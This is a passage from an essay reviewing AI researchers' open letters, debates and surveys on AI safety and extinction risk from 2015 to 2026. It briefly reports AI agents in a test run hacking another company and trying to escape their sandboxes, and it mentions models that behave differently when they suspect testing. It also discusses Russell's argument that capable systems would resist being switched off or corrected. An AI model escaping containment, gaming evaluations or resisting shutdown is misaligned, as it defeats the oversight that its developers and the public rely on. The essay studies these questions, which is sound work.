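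| Gravest harm named | Losing control of civilisation | Errors, bias, loss of privacy, criminal use and effects on jobs | Extinction |
| Signatures | 31,810 on FLI's page | 19 | Over 300 on the first day |

FLI made the most specific demand. It called for a public and verifiable pause, and for a government moratorium if the companies refused. The companies and outside experts would use the pause to agree on shared safety rules. FLI cited the molecular biologists' Asilomar meeting as a precedent, a comparison that Horvitz and Selman had treated with caution. In the same letter, FLI also asked for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research", a request that got much less attention than the pause.

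The AAAI presidents offered what they called "a balanced perspective". They began with the benefits of AI, from cancer screening to protein structures, and their list of concerns did not include extinction, loss of control or any need for a pause. They encouraged AAAI and its members to do more on safety and reliability, ethics and effects on society, in particular by rewarding good work on these subjects and giving responsibility and ethics their own tracks at the main conferences. AAAI could take such steps itself, but it had no power to pause AI development. The presidents also wanted governments to give scientists the resources to study large models, and companies to open their models to university researchers. Many of their colleagues would have welcomed both proposals, whatever they thought of the risks.

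The presidents added that the views were their own and not necessarily those of their institutions, and they could hardly have been speaking for AAAI when they were asking it to act. Their letter still has an advantage over the others as evidence, because the number of people who could have signed it is known. The signatories include everyone who had led the society since 1991 except the president of 1997–99. Nineteen signatures from such a small group are probably better evidence of the attitude of AAAI's leaders than 31,810 signatures from around the world are of any group's attitude.

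The Center for AI Safety limited its 2023 statement to one claim, that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories on the day of release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified signatures by email or personal contact. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and those companies continued to develop AI. The statement contains no estimate of how likely extinction is or when it might happen, and it proposes no way to prevent it. This meant that people who wanted to halt AI development could sign it, as could people who wanted to build advanced AI first and do so carefully.

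Horvitz signed both the presidents' letter and the extinction statement, so the letter's omission of extinction does not mean that all its signatories dismissed the idea. They needed a text that 19 people with different views could accept. Even so, these senior AAAI figures chose not to name a danger that was widely discussed that spring.

### Why people signed

The number of signatures on these lists may reflect how broad the wording is rather than how much the signatories agree. Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), tested this on the pause letter in *Why They're Worried*, a course project. They emailed 143 of the early signatories and received 37 replies, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about.

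Some signatories hardly agreed with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had also signed the 2015 letter, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One person who asked to stay anonymous had not read the whole letter, but signed in the hope of slowing the race between companies or attracting the attention of regulators and the public. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia hoped to help cautious companies justify their caution. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand said that one weighs up such a document, and that on average its sentiment matched his own.

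The sample is small, and people with something to explain may have been keener to reply. The students also wrote to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, which skews the sample further. But the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) own account supports the same conclusion. FLI wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff had written the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell, other experts and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign, and FLI acknowledged that not all of them fully agreed with it.

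Someone leaked the letter before its release, and people maliciously added false names. FLI said it had tightened its checks, which already included the email confirmation and staff review it had described for an earlier letter (Future of Life Institute, 2016). The tighter checks may be why FLI's page shows 31,810 signatures, while Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000.

The objection therefore holds, though for a different reason from the one its proponents usually give. People may sign even a precisely worded letter for its effect, without agreeing with what it says. The pause letter was specific, naming a particular model, a minimum number of months and a list of new regulations, and people who rejected most of that signed it anyway.

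The extinction statement is harder to dismiss as evidence of what its signatories believed, because it is only one sentence long and nobody could have signed it while disagreeing with most of it. Signing also carried some professional risk because researchers in the field disliked speculation, particularly for people whose names appeared next to their employers'. Signatories could not have thought the subject absurd, though they might still have thought extinction very unlikely and wanted precautions anyway, as in the insurance argument.

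The 2015 letter was worded broadly enough that people who later took opposite sides could sign it. Of the first 14 signatories listed, at least eight also signed the extinction statement: Russell, Horvitz, Hinton, Bengio, Peter Norvig and DeepMind's three founders. LeCun signed the 2015 letter as head of Facebook's AI laboratory, but in 2023 the Center pointed out that no leaders from Meta, Facebook's parent company, had signed its statement.

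### When a society speaks as a body

A society must follow its own rules when it takes an official position. According to IEEE's *Policy Positions*, the engineering institute's board of directors approves positions on behalf of the global membership. Subordinate units may issue statements within their own remit if these do not conflict with IEEE's global policies.

The board of IEEE-USA, an IEEE unit with nearly 150,000 members, adopted a position on AI on 17 November 2023. *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) asks the government to require audits, hold developers liable for harm, and invest in AI research to keep the country competitive while mitigating risks. It seeks to prevent critical failures and "even the loss of life", but it does not mention extinction or loss of control, or ask for a pause. One recommendation, on finding features of AI systems that could make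 current tests misleading, is a request for safety research, though it does not use that term. Researchers now worry a good deal about models that behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

IEEE-USA described this position as the considered judgement of a group of members with expertise in the subject, and warned that it did not necessarily reflect the views of IEEE. But IEEE's *Related Initiatives & Committees* describes such positions, which its American AI committee uses in lobbying, as "a consensus viewpoint" of the members in the United States, who number nearly 150,000.

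The British Computer Society, now called BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, took the clearest position against the warnings. Its open letter, circulated in June 2023, began, "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". The letter said AI would be a force for good if people got the critical decisions right. BCS wanted Britain to lead in setting professional standards, with licensed practitioners and proper regulation. Its technical advisers argued that a halt would fail because some countries and organisations would ignore it, giving bad actors an advantage.

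More than 1,370 people signed. Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, said this showed that the technology community did not believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". That is doubtful. On its signing page, *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, BCS told people that by signing they agreed that the UK could help to lead and implement international standards. Someone who cared about standards and had no opinion on extinction could easily have signed. The objection to FLI's letter applies at least as well to this one. The letter also gives no argument for its first sentence, and the condition about getting decisions right almost cancels that claim.

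ACM came closest to an official warning about losing control of AI, although it did so through a regional committee. In October 2025 its Europe Technology Policy Committee released a policy brief by seven authors on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. The brief discussed how self-optimising technology could escape human control and recommended changes to the EU's AI Act. In ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025), co-author Gerhard Schimpf said that AI systems with the potential to move beyond human control, and the associated risks, "are realities". The brief's main recommendations concern regulation and do not include funding for safety research.

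AAAI's founders wanted to understand thought and intelligent behaviour and to reproduce them in machines. AAAI now states its mission as to "advance and integrate safe and responsible AI to benefit society". This mission and its 2025 request to the US government for a larger AI Safety Institute are a real commitment to safety in the broad sense, but they do not show whether the society considers loss of control a serious danger.

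### From research to regulation, 2025–26

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. FLI now counts 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as it shows for the pause letter. The consensus requirement would give scientists something close to a veto, but the statement does not specify who would declare that a consensus existed. Professional societies are the obvious candidates, but they have trouble speaking for their members even on much easier questions.

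By 2026 researchers made up a smaller part of the coalition. Teachers' and actors' unions, religious groups and campaigns such as Pause AI support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), launched in March. The same month, Nobel laureates and former heads of government joined AI leaders in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), which describes the gap in governance as "becoming a crisis".

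Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that in July company employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down. They feared that companies were close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wanted the means to "deliberately pace" development ready in advance but, as Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* noted, did not call for an immediate pause. The scenario they feared was roughly the intelligence explosion that Horvitz's panel had doubted, but people working on the systems now described it as a near-term possibility.

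A 28 July copy of the list, made by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, contains 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Outsiders cannot assess the expertise of people who withhold their names. But these people, nearly a quarter of the signatories, apparently thought that signing openly might harm them, so they are less likely to have signed casually.

That summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test run hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter asking the US Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). FLI and Consumer Reports were among the signatories, who wrote that it should now be clear that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks".

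The following week, the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Unlike the earlier letters, this warning came from scientists speaking as an official body. On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed these calls on behalf of FLI, which eleven years earlier had asked for research on how to avoid pitfalls. Aguirre also demanded further measures, including licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI systems that improve themselves.

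AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, appears to have issued no public statement of its own in 2026 on the summer's incidents, the employees' appeal or the proposed ban on superintelligence. Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), an interview with the society's executive director, Meredith Ellison, says AAAI works with researchers and policymakers to provide guidance.

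The call for research has continued mainly in joint research agendas. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, is a direct successor to the document that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark attached to the 2015 letter. It still has headings for verification and validation, but it begins with risk assessment because researchers now have powerful systems to test. It also gives the assessment of loss-of-control risk its own heading, alongside system evaluations. The 2015 document put that risk at the end of its long-term priorities, for readers who accepted that such powerful systems might one day exist.

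## Researchers' objections to making safety a priority, and the replies

AI researchers who doubted the case for safety research mostly argued in interviews, blog posts and conference debates, which gave them more room to explain themselves than a petition would. Researchers' estimates of the risk vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

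### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a member of Horvitz's panel who had become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known objection in early 2015. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people might settle Mars in a few hundred years and some might then die from overcrowding, but nobody can usefully work on that problem today. Ng accepted that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he did not "know how to productively work on that".

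Andrew Ng had technical reasons for thinking the threat from AI was distant. Translation systems had processed almost every text available in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. Ng concluded that people must learn by a very different method, which researchers had yet to find. In *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he added that almost all the value of deep learning came from training on labelled examples, so the supply of labelled data limited it. He also thought that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to waste resources, when job losses were a nearer problem.

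The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought malevolent AI was centuries away. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he pointed out that a program could label pictures of cats without knowing what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than salamanders. The Roomba, a vacuum cleaner made by his former company, treated a person like any other obstacle. Brooks didn't expect faster computers to solve this. Aeroplanes had existed for over a century before researchers got one to land on a branch like a bird, which required new mathematics.

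Brooks also cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which found that experts had predicted no better than anyone else. He concluded that everybody was guessing. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Sotala's reply that if everybody was guessing, Brooks could not be confident that human-level AI was too far away to worry about. MIRI also argued that Brooks had confused how bad the danger was with how soon it would come. Nick Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most surveyed experts did, but still wanted people to start work on safety. Even if such AI were 200 years away, it would come too soon if a safe version were 250 years away.

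Stuart Russell made the same point more generally in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start depends on when a danger will arrive and how long it takes to prepare. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing. He also rejected the Mars comparison, because nobody was trying to send billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought AI development was more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

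Russell's asteroid comparison has a weakness too, because it shows that waiting is risky without showing that early research will help. Astronomers could measure the asteroid's size and orbit, so engineers would know what they had to deflect. In 2015 nobody knew how a dangerous AI system would work, which was much of the reason Ng saw nothing productive to do.

Fortune (2016) quoted Ng as saying that he had no objection to committees on AI safety but did not want to be on one. In December 2015 he and LeCun had debated the subject with Shane Legg of DeepMind, Gary Marcus and others at the main machine learning conference, now called NeurIPS. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, reported that the panellists disagreed more about when safety research should start than about whether it should happen. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had an interest in finding agreement, but Ng's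 remarks support the description.

### The poll of AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, another member of Horvitz's panel and the head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with data. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions. Its only question, which followed Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

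| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He added the last two rows together to get 92.5% and described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He concluded that these Fellows saw no threat, though he had not asked them about danger. "More than 25 years" could mean 2042 or the year 3000, and people can consider something both distant and dangerous.

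Russell, one of the 80 respondents, had chosen "more than 25 years", and Etzioni counted his answer as evidence that experts were unworried. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale University, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom expected superintelligence later than many experts did, so by Etzioni's reasoning even Bostrom saw no threat. They wrote that the same data could have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", and that Etzioni's logic would also justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change.

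Dafoe and Russell also cited an earlier survey by Bostrom of highly cited AI researchers. More than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that the effects of human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic on balance. The survey used a better question, but the evidence was thin. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, noted that only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors had responded, so "more than half" might mean 15 people. Walsh also criticised Etzioni's poll for its ambiguous question and coarse answer options.

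Etzioni published a friendly response. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended the use of data but did not address the complaint that he had never asked about a threat.

Other outlets repeated his interpretation. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* summed up their opinion as "Not much" and reported that 92% of those surveyed placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. Etzioni's own view was milder. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years. He thought the danger was not urgent, but many readers must have concluded that experts had dismissed it. MIT Technology Review seems to have softened the headline later, since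 AI Impacts, which consulted the article in 2019, cites it as "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think".

### Whether it is still too early

None of the 80 Fellows expected superintelligence by 2026, and they were right, since no system today is much better than the best people in practically every field. But Ng's and Etzioni's technical reasons for expecting a long wait have held up much less well.

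Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, so the shortage of labelled data Ng described no longer limits them. Ng had hoped for such a breakthrough and said nobody could predict when it would come. Etzioni's institute once offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam. None of the roughly 8,000 teams that entered scored above 60%, but any leading model would now pass easily. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even LeCun made an exception for these two fields when he said at an event in Seoul in October 2026 that AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

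Brooks has been right about robots. In mid-2026, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had reliably demonstrated a robot that could help an old person with even one task, such as getting out of bed. He does not expect a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. But in 2014 he argued that a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands or other tools, and a deep understanding of people. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had no hands and probably lacked most of the understanding he had in mind.

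People who say it is too early should be able to say what would change their minds. Etzioni did so in 2020, listing warning signs that included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and success at limited versions of the Turing test. He thought people would still have plenty of time to design off-switches after they appeared. But such signs can appear gradually and ambiguously. Waymo's self-driving taxis served five major American cities in 2025, yet Brooks points out that the company's staff still step in remotely when a car gets stuck, so an optimist can say that this sign has not yet appeared.

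Ng still calls warnings of extinction science fiction. Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng also described them in September as a PR wave meant to shape regulation, as he had told a US Senate forum in 2023. Ng may be right about some people's motives, but that would not show how large the risk is.

His doubts about productive work were partly justified. Russell and his co-authors made mathematical proof central to their 2015 research agenda, and ten years later Russell wondered whether proving neural networks safe was hopeless. Researchers who start early may prepare for the wrong kind of machine. As of late 2026, however, researchers have capable systems to test and real failures to study, so "too early" is no longer a good reason to delay the work.

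### Intelligence is not like temperature

In July 2015 Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, tried to correct some press coverage of AI risk in a statement published by Etopia News. He had just won one of the research grants funded by Musk's donation. He objected to the idea that AI systems were less intelligent than people but would soon catch up, because it treated intelligence as "a one-dimensional quantity, like temperature". He said computers already far surpassed people at calculation and at organising the contents of the web, but were still much worse at many other things. He expected them to overtake people in many more respects, though perhaps not all. He also said that AI progresses through many separate innovations, so no system would suddenly "wake up" and discover that it was intelligent.

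This is a serious objection to the simplest picture of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine keeps increasing one quantity called intelligence. Dietterich had already given more specific reasons in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014). He said he saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improvement was likely, though he did not rule it out. He said most learning systems could not run indefinitely because they ran out of memory. CALO, a military-funded digital assistant he had worked on, filled its disks after about a week.

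Dietterich and Eric Horvitz added a theoretical argument in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, which Communications of the ACM published in October 2015. They wrote that an intelligence explosion ran counter to the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even an enormous increase in computing power barely helps. But Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that nobody had studied the question formally, and that a system improving its own design might still make "significant jumps". The same limits also apply to human brains, and don't show how far a machine could exceed human ability.

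Russell answered a similar argument from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. On machines becoming conscious, MIRI quotes Russell as saying that the primary concern is their ability to make good decisions in pursuit of a badly chosen objective, "not spooky emergent consciousness".

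Dietterich was right that abilities would develop unevenly. AI can now prove difficult theorems, while robots can't reliably help someone out of bed. This unevenness has offered little protection, because a system needs only a few well-developed abilities to break into a computer network. It is less clear whether gradual progress will give people time to respond. LeCun said in Seoul that AI develops step by step across many fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule over people. The company employees who appealed to the US government in July feared that automated research would make the steps come too quickly.

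### Bugs, criminals and misplaced trust

Dietterich thought people were worrying about the wrong dangers. In his 2014 conversation with GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, he put crime first, expecting malicious programs that mutate over time and imitate users on banking websites, and bots that spread false rumours to move share prices. After Musk's gift, he stressed ordinary mistakes, telling Oregon State University that a computer could beat people at chess and still make a wrong move.

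In their 2015 article, he and Horvitz listed five kinds of risk that they wanted computer scientists to concentrate on:

| Risk | How it arises | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | Programmers make errors, or a system meets a situation nobody foresaw | Verification, and a monitoring layer that checks the system as it runs |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers alter a system's training data or preferences | Systems that can survive large attacks and detect abnormal behaviour |
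| The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" | A system carries out an instruction too literally | Systems that work out what people mean and ask when unsure |
| Shared autonomy | A person takes over from a machine without understanding the situation | Systems that see a handover coming and brief the person |
| Economic effects | Automation changes jobs and the distribution of wealth | Work with economists on sharing the benefits |

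Misplaced trust does the most damage when people and automated systems share control. Dietterich and Horvitz cited airline accidents in which pilots took over from the autopilot and misunderstood what was happening. A pilot who trusts the autopilot stops paying close attention and is then badly prepared to take back control.

The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" is very close to what other researchers call the alignment problem. Dietterich and Horvitz imagined a self-driving car that is told to get to the airport as quickly as possible and drives at 125 miles an hour. Russell explained mathematically why this happens. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. The car's objective includes travel time but not pedestrian safety, so the car gives up any amount of safety to save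 a second.

Both sides therefore agreed on how such failures happen but disagreed about how capable the system would be at the time. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted machines that stop and "ask for directions", which would work well for a car. Russell worried about a system capable enough to see that people might change its objective, which would give it a reason to avoid asking.

Dietterich supported safety research despite his objection. He and Horvitz asked funding agencies to support more work on most of these risks. They also wanted deeper study of how people might lose control of AI, though they considered the danger "very small and far in the future". In 2014 Dietterich had told GiveWell that AI researchers regarded safety as a legitimate subject but funders preferred to pay for better capabilities. He thought grants would attract academics to the subject, and that getting the National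 Science Foundation, a major US government funder of research, interested would help in the long run. Following his list would shift much of the money towards software engineering, security and the design of controls for human operators.

The incidents of 2026 support his emphasis on security, but they also make it harder to separate security from loss of control. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reported that LeCun blamed the incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test their agents. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the break-ins, but the leaks don't explain why the agents tried to get out. Dietterich had anticipated part of this in July 2015, when he said that bugs could also cause a loss of control and warned that making computers more secure against attackers might also make faulty programs harder to stop.

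Gary Marcus (2026) made a newer version of the argument that September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He wrote that AI already causes harm and carries many real risks, but that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. In 2015 he had sided with Legg on the need to prepare, so his complaint is about which dangers get attention.

### Building it first

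Another objection is that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it works. According to Conn, LeCun declined to discuss human-level intelligence in the 2015 debate because he was not sure what the term meant, and he added that nobody knew what a superintelligent AI would look like. Engineers learn to make a technology reliable by building it, watching it fail and improving it. On this view, safety is part of building good AI, and researchers in a separate safety field would be studying imaginary machines. In Seoul, LeCun compared AI with jet aircraft, saying that with suitable safety standards AI would be safer to develop than jets are.

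He has also long argued that AI will lack the drives that make people dangerous, and that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody built one in. Russell replied that nobody would need to build one in, since staying switched on helps with almost any objective. If Russell is right, researchers can learn something about a dangerous system without knowing its design. Legg replied more practically in 2015 that early work would give researchers a framework for steering AI in a good direction, and that it was better to prepare before anyone needed the answers.

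Brooks raised a related objection, that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell agreed that it might, but saw no reason why it would avoid that trouble if its objective didn't account for it. Today's language models complicate both positions. They can often work out what people mean from an ordinary sentence, but AAAI's 2025 panel still called the methods for making them behave well extremely brittle.

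LeCun was largely right about method, since much of today's safety research consists of experiments on capable models that did not exist in 2015. But now that such models exist, his point strengthens the case for safety research. It is also convenient for companies, which can justify building a more powerful model by saying they need one to study. Jet engineers could learn from crashes because each crash did limited damage, and the argument works for AI only as long as its failures stay limited too.

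LeCun could reply that language models are the wrong systems to study. He has left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, and he believes AI needs a new design that can understand its surroundings and predict what will happen next. If he is right, much of the current safety research may not apply to systems built that way.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expected it to change the world a great deal, but over decades, because organisations adapt slowly to new tools. A model may improve quickly in the laboratory while hospitals and courts work much as before. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished what a system can do from how much power people give it, and wanted to limit that power with familiar measures such as restricted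 access, monitoring and fail-safes.

They doubted that making the model itself safe would achieve much. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the user is a salesperson or a fraudster, so email filters and banks have to provide much of the protection. Like Dietterich, they would keep safety research but change what it studies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on slow adoption, which is plausible for hospitals but less so for AI companies. A company can put a new model to work on its own research the day training ends, without waiting for customers or regulators. The argument also depends on people applying the familiar measures competently. OpenAI knows as much about its agents as anyone, yet some of those agents hacked another company during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that this calls for better containment. But if a leading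 AI company gets containment wrong, less expert organisations probably will too.

### Who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the Fellows who answered Etzioni's poll, left Google in 2023 and told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which researchers had placed decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades. He was still warning of "huge dangers" in November 2026, CBS News reported in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

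Both men had signed the 2015 letter and could have read the arguments about control long before. What changed was largely their estimate of how much time was left, as with the colleagues Bart Selman described after 2009. This is a problem for anyone who still relies on the Mars comparison, because Hinton had also thought the danger was far away until he saw what the new models could do.

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has watched the same models improve. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had no concerns about extinction. He disagrees with them partly about whether systems like today's language models can become intelligent enough to be dangerous, a question none of the three can yet settle.

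## What surveys of AI researchers found

Journalists ask famous researchers such as Hinton, Bengio and LeCun about extinction, but most AI researchers have never given an interview on the subject or signed an open letter, so surveys are the best evidence of what they think. Etzioni polled a small group of senior researchers on a single question about timing, but larger surveys have covered safety and included thousands of people. Most respondents wanted society to prioritize safety research more, though very few named extinction or loss of control as their greatest worry.

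### Growing support for safety research

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the longest series of surveys. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it sent its surveys to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025, reports the results up to 2023.

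They asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it currently does. Respondents first read a definition, which covers AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving their capabilities. It leaves out any extra safety that comes simply from making systems more capable. Respondents also saw four examples:

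- making machine learning easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety
- research on long-term existential risks from AI
- formal verification of AI systems
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI

This is a broad definition. Someone who studies how governments could share the profits from automation might qualify under the last example.

| Year | Answers to this question | Wanted more priority for safety research | Margin of sampling error |
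|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% | about 8 points |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% | about 6 points |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | about 2.5 points |

Each participant received a random selection of the questions, so only 1,329 of the 2,778 participants in 2023 answered this one. The margins in the last column are calculated from the sample sizes and account only for random sampling error. Support rose between 2016 and 2022 by far more than sampling error can explain. It hardly changed over the following year, although ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared then.

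Most of the rise may have come even earlier. In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors, about 17% of those they contacted. Of the respondents, 68% wanted more priority for safety research. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the 2016 questions, so the figures may not be strictly comparable. If they are comparable, many researchers came to favour more safety research before chatbots became famous. In that case, Hinton and Bengio, who revised their timelines after seeing much later models, would be atypical.

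### Important, but no more valuable to work on

Respondents were less enthusiastic about alignment in particular. Grace and colleagues gave them a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives. In 2023, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today.

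Some of them may have agreed with Andrew Ng that a problem can be serious even if nothing useful can be done about it yet. Others may have thought their own subject just as valuable. The answers don't distinguish between these views. Still, this question was the closest the AI Impacts surveys came to asking researchers to choose between safety and other work, and safety did much worse on it than the 70% suggests. But respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated Russell's problem as more important, more urgent and harder than those in 2016 had.

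In 2023, 55% of respondents also said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one. Seven months after the pause letter, support for safety research was about twice as common as a preference for slower AI progress.

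Respondents took the intelligence explosion more seriously than Eric Horvitz's panel had in 2009. They read a short version of the argument, in which AI takes over nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in 2016. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of first surpassing them at every task.

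### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London (UCL) asked a more open question in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026). The team sampled researchers who had written AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, including scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 of these researchers, chosen at random, and analysed 4,260 responses.

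One item was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote something in reply. The researchers read the answers and sorted them into about 50 categories, including these:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
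| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Only about 126 people mentioned existential risk. One respondent in the largest category wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but feared what people would do with much less capable systems.

The 3.4% somewhat understates concern about very capable AI, because the researchers divided that concern among several categories. Adding alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%. The true figure is probably lower, since an answer could be placed in up to three categories, and the shares for all the categories add up to about 137%. But concern about misuse was also divided among categories, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical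 use.

About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to worry most about existential risk or alignment, but few in either group did (5% compared with 1%).

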